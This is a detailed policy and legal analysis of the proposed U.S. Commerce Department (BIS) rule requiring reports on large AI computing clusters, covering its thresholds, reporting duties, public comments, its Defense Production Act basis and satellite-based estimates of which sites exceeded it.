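Both versions of the test count a cluster's maximum speed "for training AI" or "for AI training". The phrase describes what the hardware can do, so an owner who uses a cluster only for inference still has to report it if the chips and network are good enough for training. Chips that can only run finished models would be exempt, since their maximum training speed is zero. California's bill was clearer because it covered clusters that "can be used for training".

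The network test indirectly exempts some inference clusters. A trained model needs only a small group of chips to answer a question, and the groups don't have to exchange much data, so the owner can save money on the network between them. If each group is small and the links between groups are slow, none of them reaches the threshold. An owner who pays for a fast network anyway, perhaps to switch between training and inference, is still covered.

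Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, told BIS that the rule covered clusters "capable of running these models". That description is much too broad, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. MIRI more usefully suggested making owners report how they divided each cluster between training and inference.

### What commenters told BIS

BIS asked for views on the technical thresholds, but the changes to the network and location tests attracted little attention. The trade associations SIIA (2024) and CCIA (2024) wanted a consistent way to count the operations in a training run and did not mention network speed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained that the rule wasn't specific enough for companies to put into practice. That was true of the network test, but the Chamber's example was whether owners had to keep reporting a cluster they had already reported.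 In its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the youth group Encode Justice called for revising the thresholds twice a year but did not mention either change.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, came closest to taking a position, possibly by accident. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the institute, Chaudhry (2024) asked BIS to set up a registry of large groups of AI chips. He used the order's original definition, which required a single data center and a network speed over 100 Gbit/s, and did not mention that BIS had just proposed to change both requirements. He also wanted chip sellers to check their chips' locations by sending signals to the chips and timing the replies. Because a signal can't travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that a chip is nearby. A regulator could use the same method to check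 which site a cluster's chips were on, but not whether the owner had connected them.

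## Who had to report, what, and how often

One company may own a large cluster's building, another its chips, while a third runs the machines and a fourth rents them. Those who "acquire, develop, or possess" the cluster had to report, but neither the order (Federal Register, 2023) nor the 2024 proposed rule defined these verbs.

The report had to disclose the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, but not who owned it. The government would have learned the owner's name from the report only if the owner filed it. For models, the order required developers to report both "ownership and possession" of the weights, so the drafters knew the two could differ.

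Developers also had to report on their models "on an ongoing basis", a phrase the order didn't use for clusters. Read literally, the order required only one report per cluster. BIS chose quarterly reports for both models and clusters.

### Who possesses a rented cluster

Suppose a cluster in Ohio has 110,000 H100s, which puts it over the computing-speed threshold even by the ordinary 16-bit count. A property company owns the building. A finance company owns the chips and leases them to a cloud company, which runs the machines. An AI developer has rented the whole cluster for three years.

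Lawyers usually tie possession to control, not ownership. Someone who rents a car possesses it, although the rental company still owns it.

The cloud company is the easiest case because its staff can enter the data hall, switch off the machines and lock out a customer. BIS also described the proposed rule as a requirement for leading AI developers and cloud providers.

The property company, which supplies the hall, power and cooling, probably had nothing to report, because the order's technical test is about a set of machines and the company has none. A landlord also doesn't normally possess a tenant's equipment. The company might still have "developed" the cluster, since the industry calls building data centers development, and an empty hall with power and cabling for 110,000 chips is arguably a "potential" cluster.

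For the finance company, the relevant verb is "acquire". It acquired a cluster if it bought one that was already working, but if it bought boxed chips that the cloud company later connected, it acquired only chips, and the cloud company developed the cluster. Whether the finance company had to report would then depend on whether the chips were connected before it bought them, even though the government had no reason to care about that.

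The developer is the hardest case, because for three years it decides what every chip computes but can't unplug or move any of them. The order's separate section on cloud services describes a customer as someone who "transacts" with a provider and puts the reporting duty on the provider, which suggests that the drafters didn't think of customers as possessing the hardware. A tenant with its own staff in the data hall and its own locks on the doors would have a weaker argument for not reporting than one that only logs in remotely. The question of possession would have come up often because, as Chaudhry told BIS, developers often don't own or directly control the chips they train on.

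BIS might have received three reports about the Ohio cluster, or none if each company assumed that another would file. Neither text gave clusters an identifying number, so BIS would have had to match reports by location to avoid counting the same chips three times. A clearer rule would have required the company operating the machines to file the report and to name the chip owner and any tenant using most of the capacity.

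Chaudhry wanted to collect the same facts from several sources. Developers would report the hardware they had trained on, chipmakers would report large sales and the buyers' identities, and cloud providers would report the types and numbers of their chips. MIRI wanted operators to identify customers who bought a lot of computing power, including those below the reporting threshold, since some might be splitting up their work to stay under it.

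Cloud providers had already objected to the parallel proposal on foreign cloud customers in the spring of 2024. CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024) argued that providers don't readily have access to information about their customers' AI training or cybersecurity practices. This is a good objection to asking operators about their tenants' models, but a poor one to asking who the tenants are, since operators bill them.

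### Covered U.S. persons

The order set no limit on the nationality or location of the people who had to report. The proposed rule published in the Federal Register applied only to a "covered U.S. person", regardless of where the cluster was located. The term included American citizens, lawful permanent residents, any individual located in the United States, and entities organized under American law, including universities and nonprofits.

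The rule expressly included an American entity's foreign branches. A branch is part of the company itself, while a subsidiary is a legally separate company, usually organized under the law of the country where it operates. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares For An AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports* (2024) noted that the rule did not mention subsidiaries, and Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* concluded that they were apparently exempt.

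The rule refers to "any person (individual) located in the United States", so a foreign company that directly owned a cluster in Texas would not have been a covered U.S. person. Both law firms also told clients that the rule covered entities located in the United States, which is broader than the text.

| Who has the cluster | Where it is | Covered U.S. person? |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware company | Ohio | yes |
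| The Delaware company's Norwegian branch | Norway | yes |
| The Delaware company's Norwegian subsidiary | Norway | apparently not |
| Delaware subsidiary of a Japanese company | Texas | yes |
| The Japanese company itself | Texas | not on the wording |

The Texas gap was probably small, because foreign companies usually set up an American subsidiary before building a cluster that expensive. The Norwegian gap was more serious, because an American company could have put its next cluster in a foreign subsidiary and argued that it had nothing to report. BIS might have answered that a parent company possesses whatever its subsidiary holds, but that was not written in the rule.

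### The filing procedure

Under BIS's existing survey regulations, as Winston & Strawn noted, nobody had to respond until BIS sent a survey. The proposed rule required a covered U.S. person to email BIS, without waiting for a survey, if it was engaging in an "applicable activity" or planned to do so within six months. For clusters, the applicable activities were "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of one above the thresholds. Covering planned clusters went beyond the order, which mentioned plans and intentions only for models.

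Notifications were due on January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15, and each covered plans for the following six months. Because the deadlines were only three months apart, a company that planned well ahead would report the same activity twice. Steptoe thought the notification itself could be fairly general and in any format.

BIS would then reply with detailed questions, which the company had 30 calendar days to answer. If BIS found a notification or an answer incomplete, the company had 14 days to correct it, and another 14 if the correction was incomplete too. It had seven days to answer any clarifying questions, the only deadline for which the rule mentioned extensions.

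A company with no more applicable activities had to confirm this by email in each of the next seven quarters. After that, it could stop until it had something new to report.

Suppose the rule had taken effect on January 1, 2025. Larkspur, an invented Delaware cloud company, agrees in March to buy the Ohio cluster on June 1. It will rent out the chips and does not train models itself. The dates of BIS's messages below are also invented, but the deadlines follow from the rule.

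| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| April 15, 2025 | Larkspur notifies BIS that it plans to acquire a cluster |
| May 1 | BIS sends questions |
| May 31 | Answers due |
| June 10 | BIS tells Larkspur that its answers are incomplete |
| June 24 | Corrected answers due |
| July 1 | BIS asks for a clarification |
| July 8 | Clarification due |
| July 15 | Larkspur notifies BIS that it acquired the cluster on June 1 and has no further plans through January 15, 2026 |
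| August 2025 | Larkspur answers a second round of questions |
| October 15, 2025 to April 15, 2027 | Larkspur sends seven quarterly affirmations of no applicable activities |

Larkspur sends nine scheduled emails in two years, and only two contain new information. It has nothing new to report in the other seven, even though it is running one of the largest AI clusters in the country, because running a cluster is not an "applicable activity."

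Even the July notification relies partly on the preamble, the explanation BIS published with the rule. The regulation required companies to identify activities "planned" for the next six months, but according to the preamble, they also had to report activities from the past quarter. Steptoe read the rule this way, as did Egan, Simon and colleagues in *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty*, a client memo from the law firm Skadden.

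If Larkspur decided in March 2026 to add 50,000 chips by August, it would probably be "developing" a cluster. It would have to notify BIS in April, and its count of seven affirmations would restart once the work was finished. If it sold the cluster instead, it would have nothing to report, since selling is not an applicable activity either. BIS would learn of the sale only if the buyer was a covered U.S. person. MIRI suggested asking operators what hardware they had sold or disposed of in the previous six months and who had received it, which would have fixed this.

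Late decisions could also delay reporting. If Larkspur agreed to the purchase on April 20 instead of in March, BIS would first hear about the cluster on July 15, six weeks after the sale. MIRI worried that a developer could similarly start a risky training run just after filing. It suggested that a company should tell BIS within about a week of deciding on an unplanned run above the threshold. For clusters, the delay matters mainly when a company buys or leases an existing one, since a new one takes many months to build.

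Winston & Strawn doubted that the rule could be enforced effectively. It included no penalties of its own, but under the existing survey regulations, someone who willfully failed to respond faced a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Prison would be the more serious penalty, since anyone who could afford such a cluster could easily pay the fine.

The firm also worried about a definition of "knowledge" that BIS had borrowed from its export controls. The definition includes being aware that something is highly probable, so companies might have had to report plans that were still uncertain. But it had no effect as drafted, because the proposed regulation never used the word outside the definition.

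### Clusters that a company already had

Larkspur bought its cluster after the rule took effect. A company that already had one on January 1, 2025 could argue that it never had to report it, because the rule used the phrase "coming into possession", which describes an event that had already happened for that company. The order used "possess", which describes a continuing state.

BIS described the duty in several ways in the same document:

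| Text | Wording | Includes a cluster already held? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | "acquire, develop, or possess" | yes |
| Preamble, discussion of the rule | "acquire, develop, or possess" | yes |
| Preamble, request for comments | "developing, or having the intent to develop" | doubtful |
| Proposed regulation | "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" | doubtful |

The preamble says that companies which "have developed" large clusters would have to submit information every quarter, which leaves little doubt about what BIS intended. But courts generally go by the text of a regulation and use the preamble only to interpret unclear wording. A company would therefore have had a reasonable argument that it didn't have to report the clusters that mattered most at the start.

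Law firms also disagreed about how long the reports would continue. Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington, said a company would have to keep filing for as long as it met the reporting requirements. Paul, Weiss told clients that the obligation would end after seven quarterly reports with nothing new. The preamble supports Covington, because it applies the seven reports only to a company that no longer meets the requirements. But the regulation supports the result Paul, Weiss described, because keeping a cluster is not in itself an applicable activity. Larkspur would stop filing in April 2027 under Paul, Weiss's reading, but would have to file until it got rid of the cluster under Covington's.

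SIIA and the Chamber of Commerce asked whether companies had to keep reporting clusters in continuous use. CCIA proposed that, after the first report, a company with no new developments could just affirm that the cluster was still operating. BIS could easily have agreed, since it had already promised a "simple notification" for companies with no changes in the preamble. It would only have needed to put this in the regulation and replace "coming into possession of" with "possessing".

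### Questions about models instead of clusters

BIS's follow-up questions had to address the three topics that the order had set for model developers, which were training, weights and red-team tests. They also had to address other information on the models' safety and reliability, or on activities or risks that raised national security concerns.

None of these mentions a cluster's location or computing power, which the order required owners to report. BIS would have learned from a notification that a cluster existed or was planned, but the regulation did not require any other details about it. Egan and colleagues told clients that companies would have to give the location of their activities. This was a sensible guess about what BIS wanted, but it isn't in the regulation.

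BIS apparently copied the order's clause on models and forgot the clause on clusters. The preamble presents all four topics as required by the order, although the order lists only three.

Despite the mistake, BIS could still have asked Larkspur for an address and a figure in operations per second, because under the rule, questions "may not be limited to" these topics. BIS presumably would have asked, but the regulation did not require it to, and a later head of the bureau could have dropped the questions without amending the rule. BIS did have to ask Larkspur about model weights and red-team tests, even though the company only rents out chips.

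MIRI noticed the omission and asked BIS to add a fifth topic covering clusters' "location, capabilities, usage, and security", though it thought BIS could fit questions about clusters under the first two. Its suggested questions went well beyond what the order required, including planned expansions, total electricity use, long-term power contracts, who could physically reach the hardware, and how to shut the cluster down in an emergency. On shutdowns, MIRI cited a fire at a French data center where it took three hours to cut the power.

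The question about electricity would have been especially useful. BIS could have compared an owner's answer with the utility's records, whereas the reported computing power depended on which number format the owner used.

Model weights drew a different complaint. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) argued that it is often unclear who owns or possesses an open-source model, since many people in several countries may have worked on it informally. Clusters are easier. Even if many companies have a claim to the one in Ohio, it is a single set of machines in someone's possession.

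### How much work the reports would take

BIS estimated that new respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Since it expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, CCIA and SIIA divided the total by 15 and got about 333 hours per company per year, or 83 per quarter. This is the minimum average, because the same total divided among fewer companies would mean more hours for each, such as 1,000 hours if only five had to report. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce mistakenly described 333 hours as the maximum that BIS expected for each company.

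All three associations said the estimate was much too low, but none offered another figure. The Chamber gave the most concrete explanation, saying that a report would need input from lawyers and from the teams that run the hardware, build the models, test them and forecast customers' demand for computing power.

*Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the rule, called the reporting cost minimal compared with the cost of developing large models or running clusters. A rough calculation supports this. At $300 an hour, 333 hours cost about $100,000, or 0.1% of the $104 million that Clark estimated for a single training run at the model threshold. A burden ten times larger would still be only 1%. The companies had a better case that reporting would take time from the people building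 the models, who were also the people who could answer BIS's questions.

Most of the burden also came from reporting on models. A cluster's operator already knows the cluster's location, which chips it contains and how they are connected, and could probably write this down in a day. BIS did not estimate the burden of the two kinds of report separately. It could have answered much of the criticism by giving companies like Larkspur their own short form.

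### How often to report

The Chamber wanted annual reports. CCIA and SIIA would have accepted reports every six months, and CCIA also asked for 60 days instead of 30 to answer BIS's questions. SIIA said quarterly reports might particularly burden start-ups, which is hard to reconcile with a reporting threshold of at least 50,000 H100s.

Annual reports would not have worked with a six-month planning window. A company filing every April 15 would report its plans only through October 15, and BIS would learn about anything planned for the following winter only after it had happened. BIS would have had to extend the window to a year, and plans that far ahead are less reliable. Reports every six months would have covered the whole year without overlapping, so each plan would have appeared once instead of twice. For clusters, BIS could have accepted reports every six months without losing much.

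The Center for AI Policy supported the quarterly schedule. So did MIRI, which considered any interval longer than six months insufficient and wanted BIS to adjust the schedule to the typical length of large training runs. Several groups also wanted faster reports between the regular dates:

- Palisade Research's *Response to DOC Proposed AI Reporting* asked for notice within five days of a major improvement in a model's capabilities that had imminent implications for national defense.
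- Chaudhry wanted companies to report unforeseen behavior by their AI systems within one week.
- IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended that BIS request extra reports, because quarterly ones might miss rapid breakthroughs.
- Encode thought a quarterly survey was generally adequate but that BIS might sometimes need reports outside the schedule.

These arguments concern models, which can suddenly turn out to have dangerous abilities, whereas a cluster changes when someone buys, expands or sells it. A report within a few weeks of each such event, plus a yearly confirmation, would have given BIS more information about clusters than the proposed quarterly emails, with less work for the owners.

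Palisade, Chaudhry and IAPS also wanted companies' employees to have a way to contact BIS directly. Palisade wanted employees to be able to tell BIS that their company's report was inaccurate or misleading. The proposed regulation did not provide for inspections, so such tips might have been one of the few ways for BIS to find out that a company had left a cluster out of its report.

### Sending and storing the reports

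Business competitors, as well as the spies that Sastry and colleagues worried about, would want a list of the country's largest AI clusters and their planned expansions. Under the proposed rule, companies would email their notifications to BIS. The law required BIS to keep the information confidential, but that requirement wouldn't stop hackers from breaking into the inbox.

SIIA objected in particular to emailing an encrypted attachment and then sending the password in a separate email, because anyone who broke into the inbox would get both. It suggested a secure website like the one CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, uses to collect software companies' security statements, and wanted BIS to store the reports in an isolated system. The Center for AI Policy recommended an encrypted file-sharing platform. CCIA asked BIS to publish its security procedures and collect no more data than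 it needed.

MIRI accepted that the information was extremely sensitive but did not want companies to use this as an excuse for reporting less. It proposed three levels of secrecy: the highest for algorithmic secrets and probably the locations of model weights, the middle for test results that BIS could share with selected agencies, and the lowest for general information. It did not assign a level to clusters' locations, but many would presumably belong in the highest because developers keep their model weights on clusters.

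BIS could have met most of these requests without rewriting the rule. The rule required email only for notifications and affirmations, and let BIS choose how companies sent answers to its questions, so BIS could have told them to use a secure website for anything detailed. The notifications would still have been a problem, because even a one-line email in April saying that Larkspur planned to buy a huge cluster in June would have been valuable to a competitor.

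## Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

An executive order can create legal duties for private companies only if the Constitution or Congress gives the president the necessary power, as Morrison Foerster reminded clients in November 2023. For the reports on AI models and clusters, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), and BIS cited section 705, which it also uses for its industry surveys. No court appears to have ruled on whether this was lawful. The legal case for the cluster reports was fairly good, and stronger than the case for the accompanying questions about models.

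BIS argued in the preamble to the 2024 proposed rule that Section 705 lets the government demand information for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. It said that large AI models are becoming important to national defense, and that whether industry can supply them depends partly on who has the hardware to build them. BIS concluded that the government may require the owners of that hardware to report it.

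### What section 705 says

The official text of the Defense Production Act, on GovInfo, lets the President obtain information from "any person", require reports and record-keeping, inspect "premises or property", and take sworn testimony. He can do this by regulation, subpoena "or otherwise", as far as he finds it necessary or appropriate for administering or enforcing the act. In 2003, according to the notes in the US Code, Congress added a sentence specifying that this power includes gathering information for studies of the industrial base.

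The power comes with conditions. According to PolicyRisk's *Investigations; Records; Reports; Subpoenas; Right to Counsel*, the responsible officials must first define the purpose of an inquiry, and no federal or other responsible agency can already have adequate data. The second condition was probably easy to meet for clusters in 2024, because no agency is known to have had a list of them. If another agency began collecting the same facts, a cluster owner could argue that BIS no longer met this condition.

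Section 705 would also have let BIS seek to enter a data center and count the chips, subject to the constitutional limits on searches, but the 2024 proposed rule did not provide for inspections.

The power belongs to the President, who delegated it to the Commerce Department in 2012 through Executive Order 13603. The department then delegated it to BIS, according to the Federal Register. The 2023 order therefore mostly told BIS to use a power it already had. Nobody seems to have challenged these delegations.

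BIS also needed clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which lets people ignore a federal questionnaire that doesn't carry a valid control number from the White House budget office. BIS planned to use its existing clearance for industry surveys, which it described as containing mostly standard questions and sometimes "a few non-standard questions". Nearly all of the AI questions would have been non-standard, so a company might also have contested the clearance.

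### National defense without an emergency

BIS gave three examples of how defense suppliers use AI: to make aircraft, tanks and missile launchers more accurate and maneuverable, to filter noise out of satellite and radar signals, and to detect cyberattacks. Its footnotes cite companies that sell such products, including Raytheon, Northrop Grumman and Shield AI, which had flown a jet drone with an AI pilot.

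These examples show that AI matters to the military, but not that models trained with more than 10^26 operations do. In September 2024, BIS predicted only that dual-use foundation models "could" improve the same products further.

A developer probably doesn't need a military contract for BIS to study it. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, quotes the Defense Production Act's definition of the domestic industrial base, which includes businesses that "would be reasonably expected to provide" materials or services for national defense, in peacetime as well as in an emergency or war.

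Under the same definition, section 705 doesn't require an emergency, which answers the most common objection to the proposed rule. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), which campaigns for limited government, called the rule an inappropriate use of emergency powers and argued that AI is not an emergency. That objection better fits the 2023 order's separate instructions on cloud providers, which Biden did base on emergency economic powers.

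The act's history makes the objection understandable. Congress passed it in 1950, after the Korean War began, when President Harry Truman wanted powers like those that had lapsed after the Second World War. According to Morrison Foerster, the powers included fixing wages and setting price ceilings. The act's current definition of national defense covers military and energy production, homeland security, space, and "any directly related activity", along with some emergency preparedness and protection of critical infrastructure.

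In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow argues that presidents of both parties have turned the act into a general-purpose economic tool under an ever-expanding definition of national defense. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that BIS misread the act. Congress did some of the expanding itself, adding emergency preparedness in the 1990s and critical infrastructure in 2003, in the same law that added the sentence on industry studies. A court would have to apply the definition Congress wrote, even if it is very broad.

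### A study with no end date

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation also objected that the reporting would be "ongoing and indefinite". This objection is better, because studies normally end, as BIS's earlier surveys did. BIS argued that it needed an "ongoing assessment" because AI is important to so many defense industries.

BIS's defenders can cite those earlier surveys, and the bureau still runs similar ones. In November 2026, it and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 organizations in additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), Newsroom America reported. The surveys are good evidence that section 705 covers mandatory questionnaires to private companies, but weaker evidence that it covers a permanent quarterly reporting requirement.

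The wording of section 705 helps BIS more. It says the President's power "includes" gathering information for industry studies, so the power may have other uses. The main grant covers reports and record-keeping and doesn't say how often the President may require them.

The reports have to help the government administer the act, so BIS needed to connect them to something the government does under it. BIS said the government might have to stimulate the development of AI models. Title III of the act allows this through loans, purchases and subsidies.

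For clusters, BIS could have made a stronger argument from Title I, which lets the President make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work when national defense requires it. In a crisis, a president might want the cloud company running the 110,000-chip cluster in Ohio to do a military job before commercial ones. To give that order, the government would need to know which clusters existed, where they were and how fast they ran. A study from two years earlier would be nearly useless, because the largest clusters would be new. BIS didn't make this argument in its preamble, perhaps because it would have alarmed the companies more than the reports did.

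BIS's freedom to ask about unlisted topics was harder to defend, because officials must define an inquiry before starting it. Questions about a cluster's location and computing power didn't raise this problem, because the 2023 order named both.

### Safety as the purpose

Critics could also argue that BIS used military supply as a pretext for regulating AI safety. The 2023 order had "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" in its title, and the RAND witnesses who had proposed cluster reports were worried about dangerous AI. BIS itself wrote that it had chosen a quarterly schedule to provide "timely information on the safety and security of large AI models and computing clusters".

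Courts sometimes block an agency's action when its stated reason doesn't match its real one. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because it found the department's stated reason contrived. A company could have cited that case to challenge the AI reporting requirement.

BIS replied that safety is part of supply, because the military can't use a model that behaves unpredictably where a mistake could kill someone, or rely on one that an enemy could disable or manipulate. BIS added that the defense industry had to prepare for adversaries who might use AI models to develop weapons. BIS gave these reasons openly, so a company would have had trouble proving that the agency was hiding its purpose. The harder question is whether protecting the public from AI counts as national defense.

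BIS quoted the definition's sentence on military production and homeland security but left out the next one, on emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure, which would have helped it most here. Morrison Foerster explained that emergency preparedness includes measures to prepare for or reduce the effects of a hazard on the civilian population. Test results showing that a model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon seem to fit that description. The law firm quoted both definitions but left open whether they covered the AI reports.

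The objection is weak against the cluster reports, because a cluster's existence, location and computing power are facts about industrial capacity. The government would have reason to collect them for supply planning even if nobody worried about AI safety.

### Congress and the courts

In a July 2024 letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Senator Cruz wrote that "Congress never expressly enacted" the order's reporting requirements "into law" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The letter was mostly about which outside organizations were supplying the department's AI staff, and it didn't develop the legal point.

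Cruz's statement is true but is weaker evidence than it appears. The industry-studies sentence doesn't mention AI, but BIS has surveyed the circuit board and satellite industries, which the sentence doesn't mention either. Cruz could answer that Congress specifically ordered BIS's study of chipmaking and could have done the same for AI.

The major questions doctrine is a more developed legal version of this argument. Under the doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court used it in 2022 to limit the regulation of power plants. The reporting requirement for clusters looks too minor for the doctrine to apply, because it would have covered only a few companies and would not have made them change what they built or how they ran their machines.

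Opponents were more worried about what the rule might lead to. Thomas Kimbrell, an analyst at the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, warned that it would extend government oversight into areas where the government "lacks clear authority". If a court had seen the reports as the first step in regulating AI, it might have taken the doctrine more seriously.

In June 2024, the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* ended the practice of courts accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. BIS would therefore also have had to persuade judges that its reading of the DPA was the best one. It could still have relied on the words "in his discretion" in section 705, because courts continue to respect discretion that Congress has expressly granted.

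No court appears to have considered whether the Defense Production Act allowed the reporting requirements. Courts generally review only final rules, and BIS never finalized this one. A company that received the January 2024 survey could have sued or refused to answer, but none is publicly known to have done either. The proposed rule didn't attract heavy opposition. Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, a law firm's note to clients, reported only 50 public comments and predicted a final rule within months.

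### Confidentiality and penalties

Section 705(d) prohibits the government from disclosing confidential information from these reports unless the President determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defense. BIS promised to treat everything companies submitted under the AI rule as confidential, which is one reason the public knows little about the answers to the January 2024 survey. According to the Congressional Research Service, anyone who breaks the confidentiality rule faces a fine of up to $10,000.

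The rule restricts what the government may disclose, but it doesn't stop BIS from using the information. Hinckley Allen pointed out that BIS might use survey answers to design new export controls. If an American company reported a large cluster at its Norwegian branch, for example, BIS could keep the report secret and still use it to decide how many more chips companies could ship to Norway. Hinckley Allen also worried about hackers, citing Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, two recent campaigns linked to China.

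The maximum fine for refusing to answer is $10,000, only about a tenth of what a year's reports might have cost each company, so the possible prison sentence matters more. BIS could also issue a subpoena.

A bill in the House of Representatives, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would raise both maximum fines to $100,000. The maximum fine for refusing to answer would then roughly equal the cost of one year's reports.

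### Renewals in 2025 and 2026

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times since 1950. Section 705 is not one of the four permanent sections.

The Defense Production Act (DPA) lapsed after September 30, 2025. In November, Congress extended it to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The annual defense act then extended it to September 30, 2026, according to the service's 2026 report of the same title. A temporary funding act became law on September 2, 2026, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Its text in the Congressional Record (2026) extends the DPA only to December 11.

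In early December 2026 the DPA was therefore days from expiring again. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that lawmakers expected another temporary funding act, lasting until February or March. They could use it to extend the DPA too, as they did in September.

A lapse might not end the reporting power immediately. Section 705 gives the President that power while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". Suppose the 2024 proposed rule had taken effect at the start of 2025. Larkspur, the invented company that bought the Ohio cluster, would have had to email BIS on October 15, 2025, when the act had lapsed. Larkspur could have argued that section 705 had expired with the rest of the act, so its two-year clause couldn't keep it in force. BIS could have replied that this reading makes the clause meaningless, and courts try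 to avoid such readings.

BIS's reply seems better, at least for a short gap. After a long gap, BIS would have trouble explaining how new reports helped administer an act that had mostly expired.

The President also has a similar power outside the DPA, under a section of military law quoted in CustomsMobile's *Data collection authority of President*. In nearly the same words as the DPA, that section lets the President demand information to administer several chapters on the defense industrial base. A lapse in the DPA wouldn't affect this power. BIS did not cite it for the AI reports, and a president who used it for them would have to show that a list of clusters helped administer one of those chapters.

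The DPA Modernization Act would renew the DPA for longer, to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, and in June Representative Warren Davidson filed an amendment to attach it to the annual defense bill (House Rules Committee, 2026). As of mid-August, the Senate had yet to see a companion bill.

The bill would create a subcommittee to assess how AI and other technologies affect defense supply chains, according to Legis1, a legislative news service. The Congressional Research Service's overview describes no new duty to report AI models or clusters, and no ban on one. Several other changes could matter if a president wanted to revive the reports:

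- The definition of national defense would include preparing for public health emergencies, which would make it easier to justify questions about AI and biological weapons.
- New conditions on Title I could make it harder to argue that the government needs a list of clusters in order to put military work first.
- The government could not use its information powers to collect sensitive personal data, which cluster reports don't need.

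As long as Congress keeps renewing the DPA, a president could bring back the cluster reports without a new law. Trump revoked the 2023 order, which removed the instruction to collect them, but section 705 didn't change, and BIS still surveys other industries. The legally safest version would be a survey that asks cluster owners a fixed list of questions about location, chips and computing power. BIS could repeat it each year if it explained why the old answers were out of date.

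## Which clusters the thresholds caught, and whether size is the right trigger

In September 2024, BIS estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded its proposed rule's thresholds for models or clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It didn't name them or count models and clusters separately. But it also wrote in the Federal Register that the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so any company over a threshold that month probably exceeded the one for clusters.

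Outsiders can roughly check this because large AI data centers are visible in satellite images. The research group Epoch AI publishes size estimates in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match the combined peak speed of a site's chips. Epoch uses 8-bit speeds without sparsity, so the reporting threshold is about 50,500 H100-equivalents. It rises to about 101,000 if the owner counts at 16 bits and the site's chips are half as fast in that format, as the H100 and most of its competitors are.

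### The clusters near the line in September 2024

In the summer of 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI was installing H100s in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives the site 25,000 H100-equivalents on August 11 and 100,000 on September 2, nine days before the Federal Register published the proposed rule. At 16 bits, 100,000 H100s can perform at most 0.99 × 10^20 operations per second. One of the largest AI computers in the world was therefore 1% below the threshold, or about 1,100 chips short of it.

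xAI may not have had all of those chips running by then. According to Semafor's *Elon Musk's new Memphis data center hits an AI milestone with Nvidia*, the company first had all 100,000 online at once in late September, and industry experts had doubted that it had the electricity or the skill to do it. For the threshold, the electricity mattered less than the wiring. Chips waiting for power would have counted toward the theoretical maximum, but chips that xAI had not yet connected to the rest would not.

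The other candidate was a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska. Epoch AI first estimated it at 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024. Epoch AI's *Google Papillion* now gives 101,000 from August 3 of that year. That is 1.99 × 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits and half as much at 16, so this site too was within about 1% of the 16-bit line. Satellite estimates aren't nearly accurate enough to show which side it was on.

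In the public data, no company was clearly over the cluster threshold at 16 bits when BIS made its estimate, but at least two were over it at 8 bits, each at about twice the threshold. BIS's range is consistent with both counts. The zero in that range may reflect the missing number format, but BIS didn't explain it.

The proposed rule also covered plans for the next six months, which would have brought in more companies. Epoch AI lists Microsoft's Project Osmium site at 150,000 H100-equivalents as of March 1, 2025, and xAI doubled Colossus 1 in February. Even at 16-bit precision, both companies would have had to report a cluster if the rule had been in force when BIS proposed it.

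### From two sites to dozens

The largest sites soon left the threshold far behind. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site doubled every seven months after August 2024. Its estimates give these multiples of the threshold:

| Date | Largest known site | H100-equivalents | Multiple of 10^20 at 16 bits | At 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, Tennessee | 100,000 | 0.99 | 2.0 |
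| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| June 2025 | Amazon's New Carlisle site, Indiana | 300,000 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site | 370,000 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 6.8 | 14 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,112,000 | 11 | 22 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 15 | 29 |

The June 2026 figure comes from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and the last one from a snapshot that Epoch AI published in late November.

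Colossus 1 was the first site in the data to clearly pass the 16-bit threshold, with an expansion that Epoch AI dates to February 17, 2025. Trump had revoked the order four weeks earlier, so by the stricter count the reporting requirement ended before any publicly known cluster had clearly exceeded its threshold.

Counting all the US sites above the threshold requires more assumptions. The counts below use the site-by-site estimates that Epoch AI published on June 11, 2026, exclude later revisions, and treat each site as one cluster.

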